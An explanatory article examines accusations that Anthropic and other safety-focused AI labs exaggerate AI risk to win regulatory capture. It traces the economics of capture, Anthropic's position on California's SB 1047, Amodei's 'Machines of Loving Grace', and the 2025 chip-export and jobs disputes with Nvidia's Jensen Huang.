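# How Anthropic and other safety-focused AI labs answered charges of doomerism and regulatory capture

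## What the accusation says and where it came from (2023 to 2024)

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude models. Its founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at the end of 2020 and started Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to shareholders. It builds frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which only a handful of companies can make. Its executives also warn publicly that such models could help people build biological weapons or could act destructively on their own.

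Since 2023 critics have accused Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs of exaggerating the dangers of AI to win rules that hurt their competitors. Venture investors and some academics made the accusation first. David Sacks, an adviser in the Trump White House, made it against Anthropic in October 2025.

In a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Michael Froman said in his opening question that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission all marketing. Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered with its account of its origins. He said that by 2019 and 2020, a group inside OpenAI had seen that models improved steadily as developers added computing power and data. According to Amodei, the group concluded that the technology would matter for the economy and national security, and did not think OpenAI's leaders were taking that seriously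 enough.

Some of Anthropic's early money came from people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour and that was an early funder of AI safety work. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led the first investment round. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, led the second. Critics have brought up these ties to the movement and its funders ever since.

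### Three charges in one

"Doomer" is a usually hostile label for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause catastrophe, and the labs mostly reject it. Critics who call a lab's leaders doomers are saying the leaders are wrong about how dangerous AI is. Critics who accuse them of fearmongering are saying they lack candor and exaggerate a danger for effect, whether or not the danger is real. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they govern instead of the public, so critics who accuse a lab of seeking it are saying the lab wants laws that serve its own interests.

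People often make these charges together, but any of them can be true alone. A researcher can be sincerely wrong about extinction and want no law that helps any company. An executive can believe in a real risk and still overstate it, because a product that frightens governments sounds powerful. And fear of a real danger, such as untested drugs, can produce a rule that entrenches big firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that drug regulation requires expensive proof of safety and effectiveness, which large established companies can afford far more easily than small innovators.

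Each charge also needs different evidence to settle it. Whether the fear is false depends on what AI systems can do. Fearmongering is harder to establish because it requires comparing what executives say in public with what they believe in private. Capture leaves more documentary evidence, in bills, amendments, lobbying letters and market shares.

### The economics behind the capture charge

The modern theory of capture goes back to *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it usually works mainly for their benefit. An industry with enough political strength can use the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has. It may seek subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, restraints on substitute products, or price-fixing. Stigler argued that control of entry is usually worth more to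 an industry than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it, while a licensing rule keeps them out. As evidence, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

That explains why an industry might want a barrier around itself. It leaves open why a firm would welcome a rule that costs the firm itself money, and Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out an answer. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm chooses its output, x, and also a strategy, a, which could be an advertising race or a campaign for a product standard. It tries to maximize

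p·x − C(x, a), subject to x = D(p) − S(p, a)

where p is the market price, C is the dominant firm's cost, D is total demand and S is what the fringe supplies. A costly standard raises C. It also raises the fringe's costs, so the fringe supplies less, the price goes up and more of the demand falls to the dominant firm. The strategy pays if, at the dominant firm's original output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. Unlike selling below cost to drive out a competitor, this requires no period of losses. A mandatory standard, Salop and Scheffman observed, "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator."

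AI safety rules could work this way, since much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a law forces every developer to spend $5 million a year on tests, paperwork and lawyers. A lab with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance. A start-up with $20 million would spend a quarter, and may decide not to enter the market. But if the law exempts small firms, the start-up pays nothing and any disadvantage falls on mid-sized challengers.

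The political part of the accusation comes from Bruce Yandle, who began reviewing proposed regulations for the federal government in 1976. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared he would get rid of them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983, explained this by arguing that regulation often has two kinds of supporters. Baptists back laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers back the same laws because they have no legal competition that day. The Baptists make the public case for laws that the bootleggers profit from. The theory does not require the two groups to meet, or the Baptists to be wrong about alcohol.

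AI looks vulnerable to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), drawing on work by Thomas Metcalf, lists three features that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, a concentration of resources, and regulators who know less than the firms do. Legislators who recognize their own ignorance turn to experts, and in AI many of the experts work for the companies, so capture can happen without bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator, also says that capture need not be corrupt.

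The theory makes capture very easy to allege. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complained that observers constantly diagnose capture but rarely test for it. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission could be made very useful to the railroads. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one interested observer expected the commission to side with the railroads, not that it did. Their definition of capture is stricter than the everyday one. It requires that regulation consistently or repeatedly turn away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry intended this and acted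 to bring it about.

A match between a rule and an industry's wishes also doesn't prove capture, because the public and the industry sometimes want the same thing (Carpenter and Moss, 2013, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*). Stigler's own data have this weakness. He found that in the early 1930s states with shorter railroad hauls set tighter weight limits on trucks, and he attributed this to the influence of the railroads, which lost the most business to trucks on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relay a more mundane explanation, which is that sparsely populated states have longer rail hauls and also fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger.

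In *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the 2014 book, Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, where the regulation leaves the public worse off on balance, from weak capture, where it still does some good but less than it could. The degree of capture also matters because strong capture is a reason to scrap a rule, while weak capture is a reason to fix it.

### From the Senate to "Why AI Will Save the World"

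On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should set up an agency to license the most capable AI models, with the power to revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards. He added that new rules should not hold back smaller companies and open-source developers. But licensing is still an approval regime, a system in which a government or licensed tester can block a model's release. This is very close to the control over entry that Stigler described.

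Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did many academics with no AI company to protect. In Yandle's terms, the accusation casts the lab leaders as bootleggers who signed a statement put out by the Baptists.

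Marc Andreessen drew that conclusion within days. On June 6, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm he cofounded, published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* on its website. Andreessen (2023) made all three charges at once. The essay argued that the fear was false because AI is code that people own and control, with no more desire to kill anyone than a toaster has. It also called the fear unscientific because those who held it could not say what would prove them wrong. Andreessen suggested that some of the people building AI talked up its dangers to claim credit for the importance of their work. He distinguished the sincere believers from the "bootleggers", chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source software.

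In July he said more bluntly, on a podcast that Fortune (2023) quoted, "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel." The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarized his alternative as letting big companies and start-ups build AI as aggressively as they could, with no barriers to open-source AI and no regulatory capture for the big companies.

The capture argument is the best part of the essay, but it has less support than it appears to. Andreessen named no executive as a bootlegger, and the United States had no AI licensing law to examine. His main precedent was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the banking reform that followed the financial crisis. He wrote that the banks that had been too big to fail in 2008 were now much larger. Peltzman agrees that the act's compliance costs drove out many smaller banks. That outcome is consistent with capture but does not show that the big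 banks designed the law to produce it.

Andreessen also stretched Yandle's categories. He wrote that anyone who receives a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. But Yandle's bootleggers profit from the rule itself, and a university researcher gains nothing when a start-up fails to get a license. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave for this claim and found Stanford researchers who had reported benefits of AI as well as causes for concern. If income is grounds for suspicion, it counts against Andreessen too, because his firm invests in the start-ups that licensing would burden. He closed the essay by promising that the firm would back as many AI engineers as it could.

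Academics were raising similar worries that year. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), a paper on how to regulate language models, described executives from companies such as OpenAI and Hugging Face as bringing industry-friendly interpretations of AI risk to Congress. Hugging Face's inclusion complicates a simple story of regulatory capture, because the company hosts openly available models and would have been hurt by strict licensing. The two firms had opposed interests, but both went to Washington, as companies routinely do when a new law is being considered.

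### SB 1047

In 2024 the argument turned to an actual bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have made California the first state to regulate catastrophic risk from frontier models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing a model and preventing it from causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. An early version also created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, and let the state sue a developer for large penalties before any harm had occurred.

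OpenAI opposed this, though its chief executive had asked senators for a licensing system the year before. Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm also argued against it. One might have expected a lab seeking regulatory capture to support it.

Anthropic took a position in between. On July 23, 2024, its state policy lead wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that the company did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made all of the amendments Anthropic proposed. Anthropic fully accepted the case for regulation, writing that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but it objected to the bill's method. It argued that safety testing was too new for the state to dictate, and that its own safety policy, less than a year old, had turned out to be full of ambiguities the first time the company applied it to a product.

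Anthropic therefore proposed deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety plan and be honest about it, but the state would not prescribe its contents. If a poor plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability even if someone else had set the catastrophe off. Anthropic argued that developers owe a duty of care because they can train an AI system to refuse harmful requests. It contrasted them with laptop makers, whom nobody blames when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, because a laptop cannot refuse to help.

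Some of Anthropic's detailed requests would have reduced the law's demands on all large developers, including Anthropic. It wanted to eliminate the Frontier Model Division, extend the deadline for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, and limit whistleblower protection to employees reporting false statements about the safety plan or failures to follow it. It also wanted to strike a section on uniform pricing for computing power and AI models, which had more to do with how AI companies sell their products than with catastrophic risk. Other requests protected smaller firms. Under one, the law would cover a company that modified someone else's large model only if the company spent at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original training cost, whichever was greater. Another would have let a state agency raise the size threshold over time, so that the law would cover fewer models.

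The legislature accepted many of the changes and rejected many others. On August 19 House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter to the speaker of the Assembly that acknowledged the improvements but still found substantial problems in the bill's structure. In Anthropic's letter of August 21, 2024, to Governor Gavin Newsom, Amodei judged that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain of this. He was concerned that the state attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm had occurred and that the rules for mandatory audits were ambiguous. But the bill would make every covered company adopt a safety plan and tell the truth about it, and he thought the burden looked manageable.

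Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones, which is nearly the opposite of the capture charge. He then convened an expert group to advise on next steps, according to a California State Senate press release from Wiener's office. Anthropic's view of the bill became harsher than the one Amodei had sent the governor. When the company endorsed a successor bill a year later, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued the earlier effort.

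### Four questions for a capture charge

Outsiders can assess a charge of regulatory capture by asking four questions whose answers they can check, and SB 1047 shows how this works in practice. The questions avoid arguments about what executives secretly want, which tend to remain unresolved.

Altman himself proposed licensing to the Senate, which gave the suspicion of regulatory capture some basis. SB 1047 came from Wiener, with backing from AI safety and other advocacy groups. Anthropic got involved late and asked for the bill to require less. A company can also shape a law in its own interest by weakening it, and critics who think Anthropic's July letter did that have a better case than those who think the company was trying to keep start-ups out.

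The bill's text is better evidence of who would bear its costs than anyone's account of it. The $100 million threshold put the direct burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors, as Amodei told Newsom. Start-ups could still have suffered indirectly, for instance if liability had made large developers reluctant to release models that others could build on.

A company can benefit from a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman show that even a cost that falls equally on everyone can raise profits in an industry that newcomers find hard to enter. SB 1047 looks suspicious because Anthropic already had a safety plan of the kind the bill required. Amodei noted in his letter that some companies had adopted no such plan. Those companies would have had to pay to catch up. But he also named Google and OpenAI among the companies with similar frameworks, so any advantage would have been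 over companies without plans, not over Anthropic's two most important competitors.

One way to test the accusation is to ask whether Anthropic accepts costs that a cynical firm would avoid. Amodei's favorite example, which he gave at CFR, is that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure the model was safe and did not want to start a race. If so, the company gave up a chance to launch a very valuable product first. But this is his own account, and a reputation for caution is worth money to a company that sells to businesses. The liability clause in the July letter is stronger evidence. Anthropic asked for a law under which a court could hold it partly responsible for a catastrophe that one of its customers had caused. It offered this in return for weaker enforcement before any harm occurred, which benefited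 the company, but a purely cynical firm would have asked for the weaker enforcement alone.

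## "Machines of Loving Grace": a benefit essay by a company known for warnings (October 2024)

In October 2024, the month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dario Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on the good that advanced AI could do. He addressed the doomer label in the first paragraph. Because he and Anthropic talk so much about risk, he wrote, people sometimes conclude that he expects AI to be mostly bad or dangerous, but he doesn't think that at all.

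He gave four reasons for having said so little about benefits until then. The most important was that he could do more good by discussing risks, which depend on what people do, while market forces will bring many of the benefits whatever he says. He also worried that an AI company praising AI can come off as a propagandist, and thought it bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", an investors' phrase for promoting what you already own. He disliked AI leaders who talk like prophets, and he thought that talk of uploaded minds and space exploration made people take the subject less seriously.

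Amodei wrote the essay anyway because he thought people needed hope as well as fear to motivate them, and that hope had to come from an outcome that would leave everyone better off and be worth setting aside their squabbles for. He still expected that he and Anthropic would keep talking a lot about risks.

### How a century of biology could fit into a decade

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which he finds imprecise and loaded with hype. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics and engineering. It can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies, separately or together, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times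 human speed. He summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, repeats the definition. In 2024, he thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. His forecasts cover the 5 to 10 years after it exists.

He then described what would limit powerful AI. More pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes, and a project can likewise reach a point where more intelligence hardly helps. Experiments take time because cells and animals develop at their own speed. Particle physicists, however clever, lack the data to choose between their theories. Chaotic systems stay unpredictable however good the forecaster is. Laws, habits and governments also slow progress, and no amount of intelligence can break the laws of physics. Amodei expected AI to find ways past many of these limits eventually,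 for instance by replacing some animal experiments with work on cells. He therefore rejected both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

His best-known claim was about biology. Many biologists think of AI as a tool for analyzing data, but he imagined it doing the biologist's whole job, including choosing and running experiments. He estimated that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. With many more talented researchers, he thought, they could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters. Many could also have come sooner. For example, scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR,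 but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. And because most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers can pursue many at once.

Amodei envisioned a tenfold speedup, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, rather than a hundredfold one, because some discoveries depend on others and experiments take time. He was less worried about clinical trials than one might expect, arguing that many are slow because the drugs barely work and only a huge trial can detect the effect, whereas regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months.

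Nearly everything here depends on the tenfold figure, which Amodei presents as a guess. The CRISPR story shows that someone could have made one great discovery earlier, but not how many more remain to be made. A list of famous successes also leaves out the ideas that gifted people pursued for decades without result.

Amodei was most confident about biology and health, the first of the essay's five areas. He expected an end to most cancer and nearly all natural infectious disease, and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan to 150. He also predicted that neuroscience would cure most mental illness. He was less sure about poverty. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20 percent a year in the developing world, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. It would take about ten years at that rate, because the $2,000 he gives for the region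 would grow to about $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten.

Amodei saw no strong reason to think AI would favor democracy. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. It would use AI for military superiority and share the benefits with countries that sided with it. On work, he thought people would stay useful for a while even after AI surpassed them at most tasks, but that the current economic system would eventually stop making sense. He admitted he had no clear answer about what should replace it.

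### Caution in the service of optimism

Amodei's answer to the doomer label is that risks are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. Written out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI could bring enormous benefits.
2. Market forces will deliver many of them unless a catastrophe gets in the way.
3. What people do now can greatly change the odds of a catastrophe.
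4. So someone who wants the benefits should put most of their effort into the risks.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that Amodei sees only harm. A person can worry about a catastrophe because there is so much to lose. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, a mostly admiring response from January 2025, concluded, "Maybe the doomers are the real optimists," after noting that the people most concerned about major AI risks also tend to have the highest hopes for the technology.

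The claim about market forces is weaker, and Amodei undercuts it himself. He says economic catch-up in poor countries is uncertain and the triumph of liberal democracy is perhaps not even likely. If so, catastrophe is not the only obstacle to the benefits, and someone who wants them might do as much good by reforming drug approval as by studying AI risk. Arena pressed this point by asking how the Food and Drug Administration would handle a drug designed for a single patient, which no ordinary trial can test. Amodei suggests that AI could help improve the trial system, but people have had creative ideas for fixing American health care for decades and have lacked the political will.

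The argument also doesn't answer the capture charge, because an optimist can want a license that keeps competitors out as much as a pessimist can. If anything, the essay implies a stronger motive, since a license to sell a country of geniuses would be worth far more than a license to sell a chatbot. The entente fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than SB 1047 did, because a ban on selling chips to China holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and costs Anthropic little. Amodei's stated reason is fear of AI-powered authoritarianism, and he may well be right, but Anthropic gains a commercial advantage either way.

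Andreessen was still making the capture charge that same week. In *AI #86* (2024), an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz praised an op-ed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy writer who had spent much of the previous year fighting SB 1047. Kokotajlo and Ball asked for more transparency from frontier developers and for whistleblower protections. Andreessen replied that most of the AI safety movement was devoted to centralizing AI in a handful of opaque, unaccountable big companies, even though the proposal was meant to make those companies less opaque.

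### The same benefits as a reason to hurry

If powerful AI would end most disease within a decade, every year of delay means millions of deaths that might have been prevented. Anyone who believes Amodei's forecasts can therefore use them to argue against caution.

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that the benefits are worth V a year for T years, and that waiting a year would cut the chance of losing all of them by q. Waiting loses about V and gains about q × V × T, so it is worthwhile if q is greater than 1/T. The size of the benefits doesn't affect the answer, because doubling V doubles both the loss from delay and the expected gain from avoiding catastrophe. The disagreement therefore depends on how much safer a year would make things and how far ahead one looks. Over 50 years, the delay has to cut the risk by more than two percentage points. For a patient who has five years to live and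 cares only about those years, it has to cut the risk by more than 20 points. Amodei's essay doesn't estimate q, so readers can't use it to work out how fast development should go.

A few weeks earlier, Sam Altman had used the promise of AI to argue for building more of it. In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) predicted unprecedented prosperity and wrote that so much potential obliges people to find a way through the risks. But he wrote little about those risks, and Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) pointed out that he didn't address the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn on its creators. He concluded that the world needs far more chips and energy, because otherwise AI would be scarce, nations would fight over it, and mostly the rich would be able to use it. Axios also reported that OpenAI was close to raising around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, so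 Altman had a strong reason to describe how valuable AI would become.

Amodei's essay is much more careful. He explains what could slow progress and warns repeatedly that the details will probably turn out wrong. But the two chief executives agreed more about speed than their tone suggests, since Amodei's entente depends on democracies "scaling quickly".

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns for AI safety, seized on those two words. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) translates them as "racing to build AGI" and calls the result a suicide race. Tegmark argued that both sides would lose if either one finished, unlike in an arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser, because developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He wanted to develop "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals, at full speed under binding safety standards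 like those for drugs. He would delay AGI until its developers could offer quantitative guarantees of safety.

Tegmark thinks tool AI can deliver almost everything people are excited about, and gives the AI work that had just won a Nobel Prize as an example. Amodei cites AlphaFold, the protein-folding program behind that prize, as a first hint of what more general systems could do. If narrow tools can produce most of the medical benefits, there is much less reason to take the risk of building powerful AI. But Amodei's tenfold speedup depends on AI that can run the entire research process, which AlphaFold can't do.

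Tegmark also raised the question of self-interest, but his suspicion was the opposite of Andreessen's. He wondered, without answering, whether the case for scaling quickly was motivated by a desire to avoid regulation, and noted that the tobacco and oil industries had made creative arguments for that purpose.

Arena, by contrast, saw the same benefits as a reason to be wary of regulation. It counted nearly 650 AI-related bills in state legislatures in 2024, expected close to a thousand in 2025, and warned that such laws could delay or outlaw much of the good AI might do while malicious users ignored them. It accepted that AI needs some guardrails but did not want society to organize itself around "preemptive safety". The point about malicious users is a fair objection to restrictions on using AI, but a weaker one to a law like SB 1047, which targeted the few companies able to train a frontier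 model.

### Doubts about the forecasts and the missing safety plan

Some readers took the essay as sincere and welcomed it. In EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'*, Ralph Losey, a lawyer who writes about technology, rejected the cynics' view that Amodei's essay was only a sales pitch to raise money.

In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of the essay but expected slower progress, seeing human imperfections, institutions and laws as tighter constraints than Amodei did. The essayist T. Greer, in a reaction Mowshowitz collected, doubted that new technology would turn into economic gains within 5 to 10 years. Expectations seem to have varied inside Anthropic too. The summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), Cowen's interview with one of the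 company's cofounders, calls Clark "relatively bearish" on economic growth from AI.

Other readers found the forecasts too modest. Amodei had expected this, and wrote in a footnote that tame is good from society's point of view because people can handle only so much change at once. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected that a prediction should describe what is likely, whether or not society is ready to hear it, though he added that he was not accusing Amodei of dishonesty. The footnote leaves unclear whether Amodei was forecasting the pace of change or describing a pace he would like. If he was shading his forecast, he was making the future sound less dramatic, which is the opposite of what the fearmongering charge alleges.

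Safety advocates mostly criticized the essay's assumptions. Mowshowitz liked it but said that it "assumes a can opener", a reference to the joke about a stranded economist who plans to eat canned food by assuming one. Amodei assumes that AI systems do what people want and that humans stay in control. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared this to admiring the light shows one could put on with nuclear explosions if one could shape them. Amodei had said that he was describing a world where everything goes right, so the criticism doesn't undo his reply to the doomer label. It does expose a gap in his argument for caution, because he says that people can greatly change the odds of a catastrophe but the essay never explains how.

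The entente drew separate criticism. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global risks, thought rival governments faced with permanent inferiority might respond with cyberattacks or blockades instead of giving up. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI safety company Conjecture, called talk of an entente warmongering.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, objected to the imagery in *The AGI Mythology*, which lists "geniuses in a data center" among the images AI firms use to promote AGI. For critics who see all such talk as marketing, a benefit essay does not answer the charge of hype, because a promise to cure cancer advertises the product's power at least as well as a warning about bioweapons.

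Liron Shapira, who campaigns for a halt to AI development, called Amodei "another Sam Altman figure" for passing over the control problem so quickly. The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch disagreed. He thought Amodei and Altman were very different, and that the essay answered the necessary question of what future people were fighting for. He considered the people building AI its most important readers, and granted that it was not the best reading for someone writing AI laws.

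## Job warnings, chip exports and Jensen Huang's criticism (January to August 2025)

The "entente" that Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* depended on keeping advanced chips away from China. In 2025 he and Anthropic lobbied to do that, which brought them into conflict with Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. By summer Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was Amodei's most prominent critic. They disagreed about jobs and open-source software as well as chips.

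### The chip export dispute

US export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips, or access to AI models, abroad. At the start of 2025, they barred Nvidia from selling its H100 and H800 chips to China. They still allowed the H20, which is less efficient at training models but more efficient at running them.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to leading American ones on some tasks. Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent, and some people took the model as a sign that the export controls had failed. Within days, Amodei argued the opposite in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year, but said companies spend the savings on smarter models and keep buying more chips. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require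 millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He predicted that several American companies would have that many chips, but that China would have them only if the controls had serious gaps, since smugglers might hide a billion dollars of trade but could hardly hide ten or a hundred billion.

If the controls held, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. Amodei thought even a short lead might last, because AI systems can eventually help build better ones. He therefore wanted the H20 banned too. In a footnote, he wrote that he did not want to deny China the scientific and medical benefits of AI, only military dominance.

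Anthropic took the same position to the government. Its March 2025 submission to the White House science office cited *Machines of Loving Grace* in a footnote and put national security first among its recommendations (Anthropic, 2025). The company also asked the administration to close the H20 "loophole", according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025). It wanted other countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements before hosting certain data centers with more than 50,000 American chips.

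The quarrel with Nvidia became public on April 30, when Anthropic commented on the "diffusion rule", a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted countries into three tiers of chip access. Buyers in the middle tier could get about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, without a license. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) proposed lowering that limit so that smugglers could not make many purchases just below it. It also called for more money for enforcement and more chips for middle-tier countries with secure data centers. As evidence that smuggling was a serious problem, it cited processors hidden in prosthetic baby bumps and graphics chips packed with live lobsters.

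Nvidia called these smuggling stories "tall tales". TechSpot's *Nvidia denies chip smuggling claims involving fake pregnancies* describes the two real cases behind them. In 2023 Hong Kong customs officers arrested two people with 70 high-end display cards and 617 pounds of lobsters. In the other case, officers caught a woman entering China with 202 Intel processors under a fake pregnant belly. But those processors were ordinary computer parts, so her case shows little about how anyone would smuggle the large chips used in AI data centers. Anthropic had better evidence in the same post, which referred to documented cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips.

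Nvidia also alleged regulatory capture, saying that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Its substantive argument was about Huawei, the Chinese company that makes competing chips. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Huang had told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that demand would continue without Nvidia and that Huawei was already moving in. Amodei had argued in January that Chinese chips would not be able to compete with American ones any time soon. The dispute depends mainly on how quickly Huawei can catch up. If it can do so quickly, the controls give it customers and gain the United States little time; otherwise, they hold China back during the years Amodei considered decisive.

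Anthropic lost most of the fight over chip exports in 2025. In April the government did start requiring licenses for H20 sales to China, which Dataconomy reported could cost Nvidia $5.5 billion in one quarter. But the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule in May, before companies had to comply with it, and in July the administration agreed to let H20 sales resume. Later that month, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised much of the White House's new AI strategy and again asked for strict export controls.

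### Half of all entry-level office jobs

On May 28, 2025, Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He said that AI companies and the government should stop "sugar-coating" this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described how employers might first stop creating new positions, then stop refilling old ones, and then replace workers with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic's research showed that people were still using its models mainly to help them do their jobs, but Amodei expected use to shift toward having the models do the jobs outright, perhaps within a couple of years.

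He again paired his warning with benefits, saying that in one very possible future, medicine has cured cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and the government has balanced its budget, but a fifth of people have no job. His 2024 essay had presented risks as the only obstacle to the benefits. In this newer argument, the harm comes with the benefits, because an AI that can do an analyst's work makes companies richer but also makes the analyst unnecessary, even if catastrophe is prevented.

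Amodei told Axios that he was "not a doomsayer", and he knew that critics would accuse him of hype. They had some reason to, because a prediction that AI will replace junior lawyers and programmers is also a sales pitch to the firms that employ them. Axios noted that he had just spent the day onstage praising what his company's new models could do. He replied that skeptics should ask what would happen if the warnings were right. That is a reason to prepare, but it would answer doubts about any alarming forecast equally well.

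Amodei's proposed "token tax" is more useful evidence. Each time someone paid to use a model, perhaps 3 percent of the revenue would go to the government to redistribute. At Anthropic's sales rate in May 2025, about $3 billion a year, the company would have paid around $90 million. Axios suggested that such a tax could eventually raise trillions, but raising $1 trillion in a year would take about $33 trillion in AI sales, more than the output of the US economy in 2025. The tax would do little to shut out competitors, since a start-up with few sales would pay little. However, suggesting a tax in an interview committed Anthropic to nothing, and Amodei was not yet supporting a bill.

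US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, and Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no relative rise in unemployment among workers in the jobs most exposed to Claude (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*). But hiring of young people in those jobs had softened, and Amodei's five-year window runs until 2030, so the data count against the early end of his forecast without ruling out the later end.

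### Huang's answer in Paris

At the VivaTech trade show in Paris on June 11, a reporter asked Huang about the jobs forecast. Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. According to Huang, Amodei believes that AI is "so scary that only they should do it", meaning Anthropic, and so expensive that nobody else should do it. Huang said Amodei also believes AI is so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs, which in Huang's account was why Anthropic should be the only company building it. Nolan (2025) reported the remarks and Anthropic's denial in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had never claimed that only Anthropic could build safe and powerful AI, and that he had called for a national transparency standard covering all developers, including Anthropic.

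Amodei had called AI dangerous, but he had not concluded that only Anthropic should build it. In his January essay, he assumed that several American companies would. He wanted to keep China from having the most powerful models. A fair summary of his view would have been that AI is so dangerous that only democracies should lead in it. Huang could have attacked that view, since it was the one that threatened Nvidia's sales. Amodei came closest to Huang's version when he talked about OpenAI. He said he left because a company's leaders have to be trustworthy and sincere, which implies that he considers some people unfit to run an AI company.

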